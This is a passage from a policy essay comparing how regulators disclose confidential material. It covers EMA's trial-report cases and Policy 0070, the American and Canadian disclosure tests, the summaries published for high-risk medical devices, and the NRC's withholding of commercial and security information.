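The same month, the FDA (2026) announced a programme that gives companies "minimally redacted" approval packages, which they can pass to regulators abroad. The programme began on 30 October with lenacapavir, a drug for preventing and treating HIV, and the agency plans to extend it to all novel drugs in January 2027. Because a company already knows its own trade secrets, its package can keep details that the public version has to leave out. Foreign regulators can check the FDA's reasoning against those details only if the company shares them.

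## Who decides what is commercially confidential?

In the European Union, the agency that holds a document decides, and a company that objects has to explain how releasing particular passages would harm it. American law gives much more weight to how the company has treated the information. Canada has settled most of the question in advance with a rule that ends the confidentiality of most clinical information once the regulator has made its decision. As a result, outsiders may be able to read a trial report under one rule but not a very similar report under another.

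### The first European disputes

EMA used to refuse most requests for clinical study reports. In November 2010, the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU bodies, closed an inquiry into one such refusal. Mondaq's *Transparency of pre-clinical and clinical trial data in the EU* reports that the agency then stopped treating trial data as commercially confidential and released a substantial amount of it.

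Several companies went to court to stop EMA from releasing their documents. AbbVie, which makes the arthritis drug Humira, and InterMune, which made the lung drug Esbriet, asked the EU's General Court to annul EMA's release decisions and treat trial reports as confidential. According to Sidley's *Highest European Court Confirms No Presumption of Confidentiality Over Documents* (2020), companies withdrew some of these early cases before judgment. As late as 2016, no court had ruled on whether EMA's new approach was lawful.

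### PTC, MSD and the 2020 rulings

The case that went furthest concerned Translarna, PTC Therapeutics' drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In July 2015, a year after the drug was authorised, another pharmaceutical company asked EMA for the report on the drug's main trial. PTC wanted the whole report kept secret and refused to suggest specific redactions. EMA decided to release it with its own redactions, including batch numbers, the method for measuring the drug's concentration, PTC's discussions with the FDA about the trial's design, and dates that might identify patients.

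PTC argued that every document in an application should be covered by a "general presumption of confidentiality". Under this presumption, an agency can refuse access to a whole category of documents without examining each one, as the European Commission can with its files on suspected cartels. The law lists documents that EMA must publish, such as the EPAR, and PTC inferred that the rest should stay private. It also argued that redacting reports line by line was extremely burdensome, and that EMA was still deciding on Translarna because the drug had only a conditional authorisation.

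The General Court (2018) rejected all of these arguments. It read the list of documents as a minimum, and held that the work involved did not justify refusing access. Courts had accepted presumptions of confidentiality to protect ongoing proceedings, but EMA had finished this assessment before anyone requested the report. Any later decision on a full authorisation would be separate and based on other studies.

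MSD Animal Health and its sister company Intervet made the same claim about toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine, and also lost. Both cases went to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, where the advocate general advising it, Gerard Hogan, sided with the companies. According to Health Action International's *Clinical trial transparency*, he reasoned in the Translarna case that trials take so much time that information about them is commercially sensitive by nature. Applied Clinical Trials' *Who Has the Right to See Clinical Trial Data?* quotes his remark that whoever had requested the report "is or might be a competitor". Bird & Bird's *Access to toxicity study reports and protection of commercial interests* explains that in the veterinary case he would have allowed disclosure only under very strict conditions. But he also accepted, as LexBlog noted, that EMA did not have to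 rely on the presumption. This left it unclear how much protection a company would get from an agency that preferred to publish.

An advocate general's opinion does not bind the court, and in January 2020 the judges dismissed both appeals. The General Court had found that no presumption of confidentiality covered these files. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), the higher court held only that a presumption is optional for the agency, which may always examine the documents individually instead. Lawyers often summarise the result as "no presumption of confidentiality", which goes too far. European trial reports are therefore open partly because EMA chooses to open them. A more secretive agency could try to use a presumption, although it would have to explain why the General Court's reasoning didn't prevent this.

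The more useful part of the ruling for outsiders is the burden it places on companies. A company must explain how access could "specifically and actually" undermine its interests, and the harm must be reasonably foreseeable. It must also identify the passages it wants withheld and describe the nature, purpose and scope of the data in them. It must do all this before the agency decides, because the courts judge a decision on the information the agency had at the time. Witness statements that arrived after EMA's decisions therefore didn't count, and PTC had very little to argue because it had refused to discuss individual passages.

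This division of work seems sensible, since a company knows better than any official which details its rivals lack. But it is demanding, as PTC had about a month after learning of the request to give its final answer. The requester fared worse, because the final ruling came four and a half years after the request, and a court order kept the report secret for at least a year and a half of that time.

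### What could a competitor do with a trial report?

Drug companies have a serious argument for keeping study reports confidential. BioWorld's *EMA appeals two rulings as transparency policy readies to come online* pointed out that most requests for these reports since EMA's change of position had come from companies with a competitive interest rather than from academics. A report shows a rival how the company chose its patients, what it measured and how it analysed the results. The company may have needed years and several failed trials to learn this. PTC called the report a "road map" to authorisation for a competing drug. It also argued that the report was worth more than the sum of its parts, so releasing it could do harm even if many of the facts in it were already public.

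Publication is also irreversible. European law stops rivals from relying on a company's data for a period after authorisation, but only within the EU. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* describes the fear that a competitor could copy a study report and use it to win approval elsewhere. PTC and the trade association that supported it also argued that companies might be less frank with regulators if they expected their answers to be published. If they were right, transparency would harm patients as well as shareholders.

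The General Court had good reasons for rejecting PTC's confidentiality claim over its trial design. PTC had not shown that anything about its methods was new, since they followed published guidelines and used widely available knowledge. A rival would still need to develop its own drug and run its own trials. Translarna also had ten years of market exclusivity as a drug for a rare disease, which kept similar medicines off the European market with only narrow exceptions. PTC also claimed that the whole was worth more than its parts, but the court found this too vague to assess.

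The court's answer on foreign markets is less complete. The judges found that PTC had given no specific evidence of the danger, and that some of the data a rival would want, such as the method for measuring the drug's concentration, remained secret. They also thought that withholding every study for fear of foreign regulators would take away the European public's right to see them. But the lack of evidence in PTC's case doesn't show that there is never a danger. If a company could name a country and the parts of a report that would be enough to win approval there, it would have a reasonable case for withholding those parts, but not the rest.

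I would also give less weight than Hogan did to who is asking. A competitor's scientists are among the few outsiders with the expertise to find a flaw in a trial and a strong motive to look for one. PTC complained that a rival might use the report to lobby EMA about Translarna. The court replied that anyone may send the agency relevant scientific information at any time, and a regulator should want to hear about a real flaw whoever finds it.

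### European cases since 2020

Later rulings show roughly what can be kept confidential. In July 2024 the General Court ruled on the European Commission's contracts for COVID-19 vaccines, which come under the same access law as EMA's files. The Commission had hidden parts of the clauses on compensating manufacturers for damages they might have to pay. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2024), the judges found that the Commission had not shown how wider access to those clauses would harm the companies, since the reason for them was already public. The Commission won on other points. The European Commission's *Statement by the Commission on the General Court's judgments* lists production sites, intellectual property, advance payments and delivery schedules among the subjects it could keep secret. The Commission appealed against the parts it had lost, and *Opinion of Advocate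 General Rantos* (Rantos, 2026) advised the Court of Justice on the appeals in June 2026.

The General Court rejected a requester's entire case in *SD v EMA* on 19 November 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Monthly Case-Law Digest*, 2025). When the EU authorised Comirnaty, it required BioNTech to supply more data on the composition of the active substance and the finished vaccine. A member of the public asked for the documents, and EMA released them with the detailed test results removed. The judges read the unredacted versions and agreed that the results could save competitors time and money. They also found that the requester had not shown a public interest strong enough to outweigh that commercial harm (ALTIUS, *EU General Court*, 2026). An appeal was pending in March 2026.

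The ruling leaves requesters to explain why a number matters without having seen it, which is hard. The court thought the hidden results were mainly useful to competitors, but an independent chemist checking whether BioNTech had met its obligation would presumably want them too. At least the court, which is independent of EMA and the company, read the hidden text before deciding that it could stay hidden.

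### How Policy 0070 works

Since October 2016, EMA has also published trial reports without waiting for requests, under Policy 0070. The policy covers the company's overview and summaries of its clinical data, the reports on individual studies, and appendices such as the trial protocol and the statistical methods. It doesn't cover the manufacturing part of the file.

The company does most of the preparation. *Clinical data publication* (Quigley, 2024) gives the timetable for a new medicine. EMA writes to the company on day 121 of the assessment, and the two agree on a list of documents. The company must send its proposed redactions no later than 30 days after the committee's opinion. EMA's review takes up to 84 days, and publication is due within 120 days of the opinion.

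The company must fill in a justification table for each passage it wants to redact on commercial grounds, much as American reactor companies support their requests for secrecy with affidavits. It must also confirm that it has checked whether the information is already public. According to LexBlog, EMA first sends back justifications that are incomplete or too general, then tests the others against the policy. The company revises the documents in line with EMA's conclusions, and EMA publishes them. Black boxes with red labels mark commercial redactions and light blue boxes mark removed personal data, so readers can at least see where text is missing and why.

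A company that still disagrees can go to court. If it seeks an urgent order, EMA publishes the report with the disputed passages hidden and replaces that version once the court has ruled, according to its *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2025). The rest of the report doesn't have to wait, which is a clear improvement on what happened with Translarna.

EMA does not publish its rulings on proposed redactions, however, and it tells companies to leave the assessed justification tables out of the final package. Readers can see that EMA accepted a redaction, but not why. Publishing some of the justifications would reveal the confidential information, but giving a short reason for each redaction, such as "unpublished laboratory method", usually would not.

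### How much text does EMA remove?

EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the first year of publication under the policy, when the agency released 1,308,244 pages on 50 medicines. Commercial redactions affected only 134 of those pages, or about one in 10,000.

Companies had asked for much more. They made 454 proposals to hide commercial information, counting each item once per document, and EMA accepted 24% of them. It rejected the other 345, often for more than one reason:

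| Reason for rejection | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Insufficient justification | 216 |
| Already public | 172 |
| Nothing innovative about the information | 61 |
| Public interest in the information | 57 |
| Irrelevant justification | 50 |

In half of the rejected proposals, then, the company wanted to redact information that was already public. This is strong evidence against letting companies decide for themselves what is confidential. They may not have been acting in bad faith, since it is easier to mark a passage as confidential than to check whether it is. But nobody would have caught these mistakes if EMA had accepted the proposals without checking them.

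EMA accepted a fairly narrow range of information as commercially confidential. Among the clinical items, the largest groups were detailed laboratory methods and plans for future development. An outsider can usually judge a trial's results without knowing what the company plans to study next, but might need the details of a laboratory method if the main result depended on it.

The figure of one page in 10,000 still makes the reports look more complete than they are, because it doesn't count removals of personal data or anything the company never wrote down. On personal data, Ferran and Nevitt (2019) note in *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070* that the policy requires companies to consider how useful the anonymised reports will be, but that its guidance on anonymisation doesn't clearly define usefulness. On what companies never write down, Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions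 For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports a senior Janssen official's advice that the safest way to protect confidential information is to leave it out of the study report. This might mean only that companies move trade secrets to a more suitable part of the file. But it gives some support to the industry's warning about frankness, and counting redactions would not detect information left out in this way.

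### Suspension and restart

EMA suspended the policy in December 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. *Legacy procedures* (Fernández López, 2024) dates the restart for COVID-19 medicines to 2020 and the wider relaunch to September 2023, at first only for medicines with new active substances. Since May 2025 the policy has also covered new uses and new forms of existing medicines, and all new applications except those for generics, biosimilars and similar copies. It includes failed and withdrawn applications.

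The gap lasted almost five years for most medicines. For the backlog, Quigley set out a proposal to publish older files only on request, which would put less strain on EMA's staff. This is understandable, but whether a researcher can download a trial report or has to ask for it may then depend on the year EMA assessed the medicine. Publication under an agency's policy is easier to suspend than publication required by statute, and EMA kept producing EPARs, which the law requires, throughout the gap.

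### The American and Canadian tests

In the United States, exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, courts generally asked whether releasing information that a company had been required to submit would cause the company substantial competitive harm, which is close to the European question. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amounts that individual shops received through the food stamp programme. The court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. Three justices would have kept a requirement to show genuine harm.

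The new test has a weakness for anyone who wants to check a safety argument. Companies keep nearly all of their unpublished trial data private, and under the test that habit is a large part of the justification for continuing to do so.

Congress had already provided a partial remedy in 2016, when it barred agencies from withholding information unless they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest that the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York applied this test to commercial information. Charles Seife, a journalist, had sought records on the approval of Sarepta's drug eteplirsen. The court ruled against him, holding that the relevant interests are the company's commercial and financial ones and that the FDA and Sarepta had shown foreseeable harm to them.

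In Europe, a drug company obtained most of a trial report on one Duchenne drug, while in the United States a journalist failed to obtain redacted material on another, eteplirsen. The documents differed, and the FDA had published its reviewers' dissents on eteplirsen. Still, the result is odd if these laws are meant to inform the public. Unlike exemption 4, European law also allows a strong enough public interest to override a company's commercial interests.

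Canada avoids most of these arguments. Under regulations in force since March 2019, clinical information in a drug application generally stops being confidential business information once Health Canada has made its final decision, whether it approves or refuses the drug. A company can still protect information that it did not rely on to support the proposed use of the drug, and descriptions of tests or methods that only it uses. In 2018, a Canadian court had ruled that Health Canada acted unreasonably when it demanded a confidentiality agreement from Peter Doshi, who wanted trial data on several products, including the flu drug Tamiflu.

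| | European Union | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Would releasing this passage foreseeably harm the company? | Does the company keep this private, and would release foreseeably harm its commercial interests? | Is this clinical information, and has the regulator decided? |
| Who has to justify secrecy | The company or the agency | The agency, often with the company's evidence | The company, if it claims an exception |
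| Can the public interest override a valid commercial claim? | Yes | No | Rarely needed, since most clinical information is no longer confidential |

The Canadian rule is the easiest to apply, because officials don't have to predict what a competitor would do with each passage. But a company could suffer real harm from a release and have no remedy unless one of the exceptions applied. In practice, Canada and the EU seem to reach similar results on trial reports. EMA and Health Canada are running a pilot in which one agency reviews the redactions and both publish the documents.

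### The price of redacting late

A judge ordered the FDA to speed up its release of the Comirnaty file to 55,000 pages a month. That was still about half the rate at which EMA published in the first year of Policy 0070, an average of about 109,000 pages a month.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the FDA, which had to process the whole file, including manufacturing records. But the division of labour must explain much of the difference. Under Policy 0070, the company prepares the redacted version and EMA checks it. The company starts this work while the people who wrote the documents are probably still working on the medicine. The FDA's own staff had to do all the redaction and checking after the request arrived, which presumably made other requesters wait longer.

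Redacting early moves much of the work to the company, but the regulator still needs enough staff to find redactions that should not be there. In EMA's first year, 14 of the 54 sets of documents failed the initial check, and 19 of the final versions weren't fit to publish when they first arrived. EMA also missed its target of publishing within 60 days of the Commission's decision because it had too few staff for the number of files.

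## Who writes the public safety summary of a medical device?

Under Policy 0070, a drug company proposes redactions to its own documents and EMA checks them. Makers of high-risk medical devices go further and usually write the first draft of the public summary. In the United States, the FDA revises this draft and issues it as its own document, the Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED). In the European Union, the summary remains the manufacturer's document, called the Summary of Safety and Clinical Performance (SSCP), and a private certifier called a notified body checks it.

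Most devices have neither kind of summary. The FDA issues an SSED only for devices that go through premarket approval, its strictest review, which covers products such as stents and heart valves. The European requirement applies to implants and class III devices, the highest risk class. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* points out that this leaves out most medical devices that use AI.

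### The American summary

When the FDA approves a medical device, American law requires it to publish a Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED). The company seeking approval drafts the SSED, as Zielinski Duggan (2021), of the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes in slides on the approval process. The FDA still calls it "an FDA document" in its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness (SSED) Template*, and asks for a balanced account of the positive and negative evidence.

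The FDA tells its reviewers to rework any company draft into the standard format. They must also add material the company could not write, such as the FDA's own view of whether the clinical results are acceptable. If an advisory panel met, the Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED) gives the panel's votes on safety, effectiveness and the balance of benefits and risks, and explains any decision to go against the panel's advice. If doctors who ran the main trial had a financial interest in the device, the FDA analyses whether this affected the results and reports what it found.

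The agency keeps trade secrets out of the SSED but includes the purpose, pass mark and result of each laboratory test. In one example in the template, the resistance of an electrical lead had to be between 25 and 45 ohms, and the lead passed. An engineer could question whether that range was strict enough without knowing how the company makes the lead.

Outsiders normally see only the final version, so they can't tell how much of the company's wording is still in it. A busy reviewer might well keep a flattering phrase that isn't wrong.

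### The European summary

Under Article 32 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, reproduced in Medical Device HQ's *MDR Article 32*, the manufacturer is responsible for writing the summary of safety and clinical performance (SSCP). The main guide to writing one is *Summary of safety and clinical performance* (2022), by the MDCG, a coordination group of EU member states. Everything in the SSCP should come from the technical documentation, the manufacturer's confidential file on the device. The manufacturer must summarise both favourable and unfavourable data and leave out anything promotional.

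| | SSED (United States) | SSCP (European Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Approved uses, contraindications, description, and any withdrawal from a market for safety reasons | Intended purpose, target patients, contraindications, description, and changes from earlier versions |
| Evidence | Laboratory tests, animal tests and clinical studies; investigators' financial interests | All clinical studies before certification, other clinical data, and data on a similar device if the company relied on them |
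| Risks | Possible adverse effects, and those seen in the studies | Remaining risks with their frequency, warnings, and safety corrections since launch |
| Alternatives | Other approved treatments | Other treatments or tests, compared by benefit and risk |
| Judgement | The FDA's conclusions and any panel votes | The manufacturer's conclusions |
| Open questions | Clinical conditions of approval | Planned and continuing studies, and what they should answer |
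| Users | Directions are in the labelling | Experience and training that users need |
| Part for patients | None | Required for many devices |

The SSCP must also list the technical standards that the manufacturer applied.

The part for patients is for people who receive an implant with an implant card, or who use a class III device themselves. It explains the device, its risks and the evidence in plain language, much as an EPAR's overview does for a medicine. The MDCG warns companies not to assume any medical knowledge, and recommends that they test the text on lay people, by a method of their choice. Friedrich (2025), in *Writing in plain language for the Summary of Safety and Clinical Performance*, describes writing in plain language as a step towards better access for patients, as well as a legal requirement.

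The European rules require more than the American ones in some respects. A company has to give the frequency of side effects over a stated period, such as five years after implantation, and should explain where the figures came from. If it used spontaneous reports from doctors and patients, it has to say so, because many problems are never reported that way.

The company must also keep the SSCP up to date, reviewing it at least once a year for most high-risk devices. The FDA writes a new SSED only for a new application or a major supplement to an old one. In 1997, for example, it first approved Abbott's Perclose system for closing punctured arteries, and it published an SSED (2013) for a supplement sixteen years later. Updates matter because many safety problems appear only after approval. Of 193 high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023, 68 had been recalled by July 2025,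 according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. An SSCP should give the date and circumstances of any such recall alongside the original evidence.

### Where can readers find the summaries?

The FDA posts SSEDs in a public database of premarket approvals, and they seem fairly complete for main results. In *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*, Swanson, Johnston and Ross (2021) found a primary effectiveness outcome and its result for all 165 trials they studied, but they had first excluded studies with missing data.

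The notified body uploads SSCPs, together with its certificates, to EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices. Use of the database was mostly voluntary until 28 May 2026, when four of its six modules, including the one for certificates, became mandatory (MedTech Europe, *EUDAMED reaches a major milestone*, 2026). The other two modules, for clinical studies and for safety monitoring after launch, were not yet fully functional, according to the consultancy DDReg. This makes SSCPs harder to check, because companies are supposed to refer readers to study reports in the same database.

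Readers should expect gaps even in December 2026. Companies had until 28 November to register devices already on the market, according to Casus Consulting's *EUDAMED trainings from the EU Commission* (2026). The makers of many older high-risk devices also have until the end of 2027 to bring them into compliance with the regulation, so they may not yet have written an SSCP. Some manufacturers, including ZimVie, have a page for SSCPs on their own websites, but a patient has to know which company made the implant to look there.

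Researchers have studied SSEDs for years, but nobody seems to have published a comparable study of how many SSCPs are available, whether patients understand them or whether they are complete. The nearest evidence comes from *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, which searched EUDAMED for radiology AI products while use of the database was still voluntary. It found only four, with no documentation of how the companies had designed or tested them. None of the four was in class III, so the result reveals little about SSCPs.

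The duty to write an SSCP could also change. In February 2025, *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* (2025) expected a revision of the regulation or a public consultation within months, and argued for bringing EU transparency about devices closer to that for medicines.

### What researchers have learned from American summaries

Because SSEDs follow a fixed format, researchers can compare the evidence behind many devices. In *Strength of study evidence examined by the FDA in premarket approval*, Dhruva, Bero and Redberg (2009) reviewed 78 SSEDs for heart and blood-vessel devices approved from 2000 to 2007. They recorded the design of the 123 supporting studies and the 213 primary endpoints.

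Only 27% of the studies were randomised and 14% blinded. About two-thirds of the approvals depended on a single study. Most primary endpoints (88%) were surrogates, such as whether a doctor had successfully implanted a lead, which may not show whether patients live longer or feel better. Only 52% of the primary endpoints were compared with a control group, and nearly a third of those controls were retrospective. For 122 of 157 endpoints, the number of patients analysed differed from the number enrolled.

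Some of these weaknesses are understandable, since a surgeon can't easily be blind to which device they are implanting. Missing patients are more worrying, because they may have done worse than the others. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes a later analysis of the same studies, which found that 20 had enrolled and then excluded "training" patients, who were treated while a doctor or hospital was still gaining early experience with the device. A hospital new to the device would particularly want to know how those patients fared.

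Dhruva and colleagues conceded that SSEDs may omit some information about the studies, according to Science 2.0's *FDA approving medical devices without sound evidence*. Some of the apparent faults might therefore lie in the summaries rather than the trials. Still, the summaries were useful public documents because they contained enough for outsiders to challenge the FDA's own standards.

Public summaries also let outsiders check what companies and doctors publish elsewhere. *Selective reporting in trials of high risk cardiovascular devices* (Chang, Dhruva and colleagues, 2015) searched for journal articles matching the 177 studies in the FDA's documents on 106 devices approved from 2000 to 2010. By January 2013, 86 of the studies (49%) had appeared in a journal. For 22 of those, the article and the FDA's summary gave different numbers of enrolled patients.

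They then compared the primary results:

| Result in the journal, compared with the FDA's document | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 69 | 45% |
| Similar | 35 | 23% |
| Substantially different | 17 | 11% |
| Impossible to compare | 31 | 20% |

Fifteen of the 152 primary endpoints in the FDA's documents did not appear in the articles. A doctor who relied on journals would have missed half of the studies and might have been misled about some of the others.

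Swanson and colleagues found that journals had published 78% of the main trials for devices approved from 2005 to 2020, and that the primary effectiveness result matched the FDA's in 94% of those published. The publication rate rose from 58% to 85% after a 2007 law required companies to register trials and report the results. Some of the improvement over Chang's figures probably comes from the method. Swanson and colleagues looked only at the main trials, and they counted a trial with several primary effectiveness endpoints as a match if at least one agreed. By this measure, the match rate was 86% even for trials completed before the law took effect.

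### What changes when the manufacturer is the author?

The tone is likely to change first. Manufacturers know that competitors, doctors and patients will read the SSCP. BSI, a notified body, warns them in *Summary of safety and clinical performance* that readers will be able to compare their clinical evidence directly with that of similar devices. A company therefore has a strong reason to make its evidence look good. It also has some reason to be careful, since *Gaps in the evidence underpinning high-risk medical devices in Europe* notes that misleading information can lead to legal action.

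In Swanson's data, FDA reviewers had judged 116 of the 128 published trials positive, so a journal article could give a more favorable interpretation than the FDA's only for the other 12. Articles did so for eight of those, and no article was more negative than the FDA. This is a small sample, and researchers may honestly disagree with a regulator. Journal articles also differ from SSCPs, which a notified body has to check. But the pattern suggests that independent authorship matters most when results are disappointing. The SSEDs recorded ten negative trials even though the FDA approved the devices and companies often supplied the first draft.

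A notified body can more easily check the selection of studies, at least in part. Suppose a company has run three studies of a new heart valve, and in one of them the valve often leaked. If the technical documentation contains all three and the draft SSCP mentions only two, the notified body should notice, because the company has to summarise every study it conducted before certification. If the company left the third study out of the technical documentation too, comparing the two documents won't reveal it, and the notified body would have to find the study some other way, for example while assessing the clinical evidence for the certificate.

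Emphasis is harder to correct. The company could describe the two good studies at length and the leaking valves in one dry sentence, and every word could still match the file. According to the MDCG, validation means checking that the required elements are present, accurate and consistent with the technical documentation. BSI (2023) adds checks of style and readability. A notified body could object under the rule on balance, but it would have to argue over a matter of judgement with a paying client.

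The notified bodies also vary a lot in experience. There were 50 of them in 2024, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025). Of the 41 that belonged to the Team-NB association, seven had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the new European rules, while 21 had issued fewer than 350.

Readers can't see what the notified body thought of the evidence. The SSCP's revision history records whether the body validated the text and in which language, but the template has no section for the body's doubts. When researchers in the 2025 survey asked 40 notified bodies about restrictions they had placed on certificates for high-risk devices, only 13 responded. Panels of independent experts provide a second check on the clinical assessment of some devices, but EMA's *Key figures in 2025* shows that they decided to give an opinion on only 11 of the 115 applications they screened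 that year.

Some text also reaches the public without an outside check. For certain lower-risk implants, such as sutures and staples, the notified body may upload an SSCP before validating it, as long as it validates it while the certificate is valid. It never has to validate translations, so if it checked the English version, a Polish patient may be reading a text that nobody outside the company has compared with the evidence.

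The SSCP is still an improvement on what came before. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* reported in 2014 that outsiders could not tell which notified body had approved a device, or on what type of evidence, and an SSCP must state both. But the underlying submission remains confidential, so outsiders cannot check the company's account against a regulator's, which Chang and Swanson were able to do. Readers of an AI developer's risk report are in much the same position. Fraser, Butchart and colleagues, in *The need for transparency of clinical evidence for medical devices in Europe*, argued for publishing the evidence that manufacturers of high-risk devices submit, including technical tests and clinical studies. An easier first step would be for the notified body to add a page in its own words, explaining the main weaknesses in the evidence and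 why it certified the device anyway.

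## What do nuclear regulators publish, and how do they mark what they withhold?

An American reactor company gives the regulator the full text of a document, usually with a redacted copy for the public. One of the company's senior officers must explain under oath why any commercial information was withheld. The maker of a high-risk medical device, by contrast, writes a summary of a file that outsiders never see.

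### How a company asks for secrecy

Section 2.390 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make its final records public unless they fall under one of nine exemptions, which range from classified defence information to maps of wells (eCFR, *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*, as of July 2026). A company that wants to protect a trade secret must claim the exemption when it files the document. If it forgets to mark a passage, the NRC may publish it.

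The company labels every page that contains confidential material and notes beside each passage the basis for withholding it. Reactor companies usually put the passage in brackets, although the rule doesn't require this. The company must also attach an affidavit in which it lists the location of everything it wants withheld and states specifically what harm publication would do. An officer or senior manager whose job includes reviewing the information must sign the affidavit. If the secret belongs to a supplier, the supplier has to sign.

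The NRC "encourages" the company to produce a public version, partly because it helps the agency answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, but the rule doesn't require one. In that version, the company blacks out or removes the confidential text and marks the gap with the basis for withholding it, such as "Trade Secret", according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Protection of Security-Related Sensitive Information*.

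The NRC then considers whether the company has kept the information confidential, whether owners of such information customarily do so for a rational reason, whether the company sent it in confidence, and whether it is available in public sources. If the claim passes, the agency must still decide whether the public's right to know the basis for a licensing decision outweighs the company's competitive concern. This balancing test makes the NRC's rule, as written, closer to European law than to the American freedom of information exemption.

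If the NRC refuses a company's request to withhold information, it has to give the company its reasons and a date for publication, but if it grants the request, it only has to notify the company. An outsider may therefore be able to read the company's affidavit without learning why the agency found it convincing. This is also the main weakness of EMA's system for trial reports.

The NRC may still show withheld text to contractors and officials outside the agency under a protective agreement, and to the parties in a hearing under a protective order. A company can't take back a document that forms part of the basis for an official decision.

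### Reading a reactor review with gaps in it

The public record on NuScale's US460 design shows what an outside engineer can still read under this system. A plant would have up to six small reactors, each producing about 77 megawatts of electricity. NuScale filed the application in late 2022, and the NRC staff found it acceptable in a final safety evaluation published in 2025. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025) covers an advanced draft of that evaluation.

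The NRC's Chapter 5, *Reactor Coolant System and Connecting Systems*, is mostly readable. For example, it gives the wall thickness of NuScale's steam generator tubes as 1.27 mm, including a 0.25 mm allowance for wear. The staff add that tubes of the same alloy in operating plants have walls between 0.97 and 1.27 mm thick, so NuScale's are as thick as any of them. They also name the alloy, which has resisted corrosion since plants began using it in 1989.

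The harder question is whether the flow in those tubes will stay steady. Water boils inside them, and under some conditions the flow can surge and even reverse, which engineers call density wave oscillation. The surges could strain the tubes, which separate the reactor's cooling water from the steam. To prevent this, NuScale set a limit based on how the reactor water's temperature compares with the steam's. Time the plant spends in conditions where steady flow is not assured counts against a fixed allowance.

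The staff approved the limit. In the public version of their explanation, several pairs of double braces enclose blank space in place of NuScale's confidential information.

| Question | What the public version gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Did NuScale analyse all the conditions in which the plant will run? | Generally yes, with an exception | The exception |
| Why did it not analyse the lowest power levels? | There is much less boiling there | The power level at which the analysis starts |
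| Why is the range of feedwater flow acceptable? | The staff accept it | The entire reason |
| Was the calculation cautious? | NuScale biased some inputs in the cautious direction | Much of the list of those inputs |

The third gap is the worst because it cuts the sentence off after "acceptable because". Without the reason, nobody outside can judge whether it was good. A figure for the flow might well help a competitor, but the staff could probably have given the reason in general terms.

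The public version does reveal a more important weakness. NuScale had used a computer model to show that its limit worked, and the staff wrote that they were "unable to determine the adequacy of the evaluation model" because of gaps in NuScale's assessment of it. They accepted the limit anyway because they judged that the calculations still gave reasonable insight into when oscillation would begin, and that the remaining uncertainty was tolerable given the risk. They had also found that unstable flow in the tubes would not push the fuel past its design limits.

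A critic can dispute that judgement without the missing numbers, but can't tell whether the unnamed exception in the first row is trivial or is the condition that would damage the tubes most.

Readers could also have learned of the issue before the final evaluation. The NRC sent NuScale a letter in November 2022, before the company had filed, and the public version lists density wave oscillation among its main topics. An engineer who had read it would have known where to look in the final evaluation, which came more than two years later.

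### Why did security withholding grow after 2001?

Companies don't need an affidavit to withhold text on security grounds. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American law already protected classified information and the details of how guards and barriers protect a plant. After the attacks, the NRC also began to withhold ordinary engineering documents that might help a terrorist.

The first test, adopted in 2002, was whether publication would give a terrorist "a clear and significant benefit". In May 2004 the commission changed the test to whether the information "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to an attacker. This is much looser, since almost any accurate description of a plant might be of some use to one. *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure* (Reyes, 2004) explains how the staff proposed to apply the new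 test.

Most documents about a reactor show how it works rather than how guards protect it, and the public needs those documents to assess its safety. Reyes, the agency's top staff official, wrote that withholding design information might hinder an attacker, but that how much it did so depended on what the attacker already knew. He added that it might sometimes be better to improve the plant's security and accept that the information was public. He also recommended releasing most studies of which equipment failures could damage a reactor's core, because textbooks and other open sources already contained similar information.

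Reyes still expected the volume of withheld material to rise, and the NRC told companies in 2005 that it would. The NRC's *Control of Security-Related Sensitive Unclassified Nonsafeguards Information* (2017) describes the most drastic step. On 25 October 2004, the agency cut off public access to its entire online document system while it screened the contents. It later restored many documents but continued to withhold some about fire protection and emergency planning by default, reviewing them for release only if somebody asked.

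This default lasted until June 2015. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Senseless Deprivation* objected that the default had deprived the public of its legal rights and given a distorted picture of safety at American plants. Its author had asked for the emergency planning files and learned that the reply was slow because the files averaged more than 550 pages per reactor. The complaint seems fair for fire protection, because fire is a hazard even if nobody attacks the plant, and outside engineers had no routine way to check how owners were dealing with it.

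The NRC now asks companies to mark security passages individually, much as they mark commercial ones, and encourages them to supply a public version. But it still waives the affidavit for security passages, so nobody has to put on record what harm releasing a particular one would do. This is partly justified, because a detailed account of how an attacker could use a drawing might itself be dangerous. As a result, though, companies have to justify a trade secret more fully than a security claim, even though a security claim is easier to apply too broadly.

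### The uranium spill at Erwin

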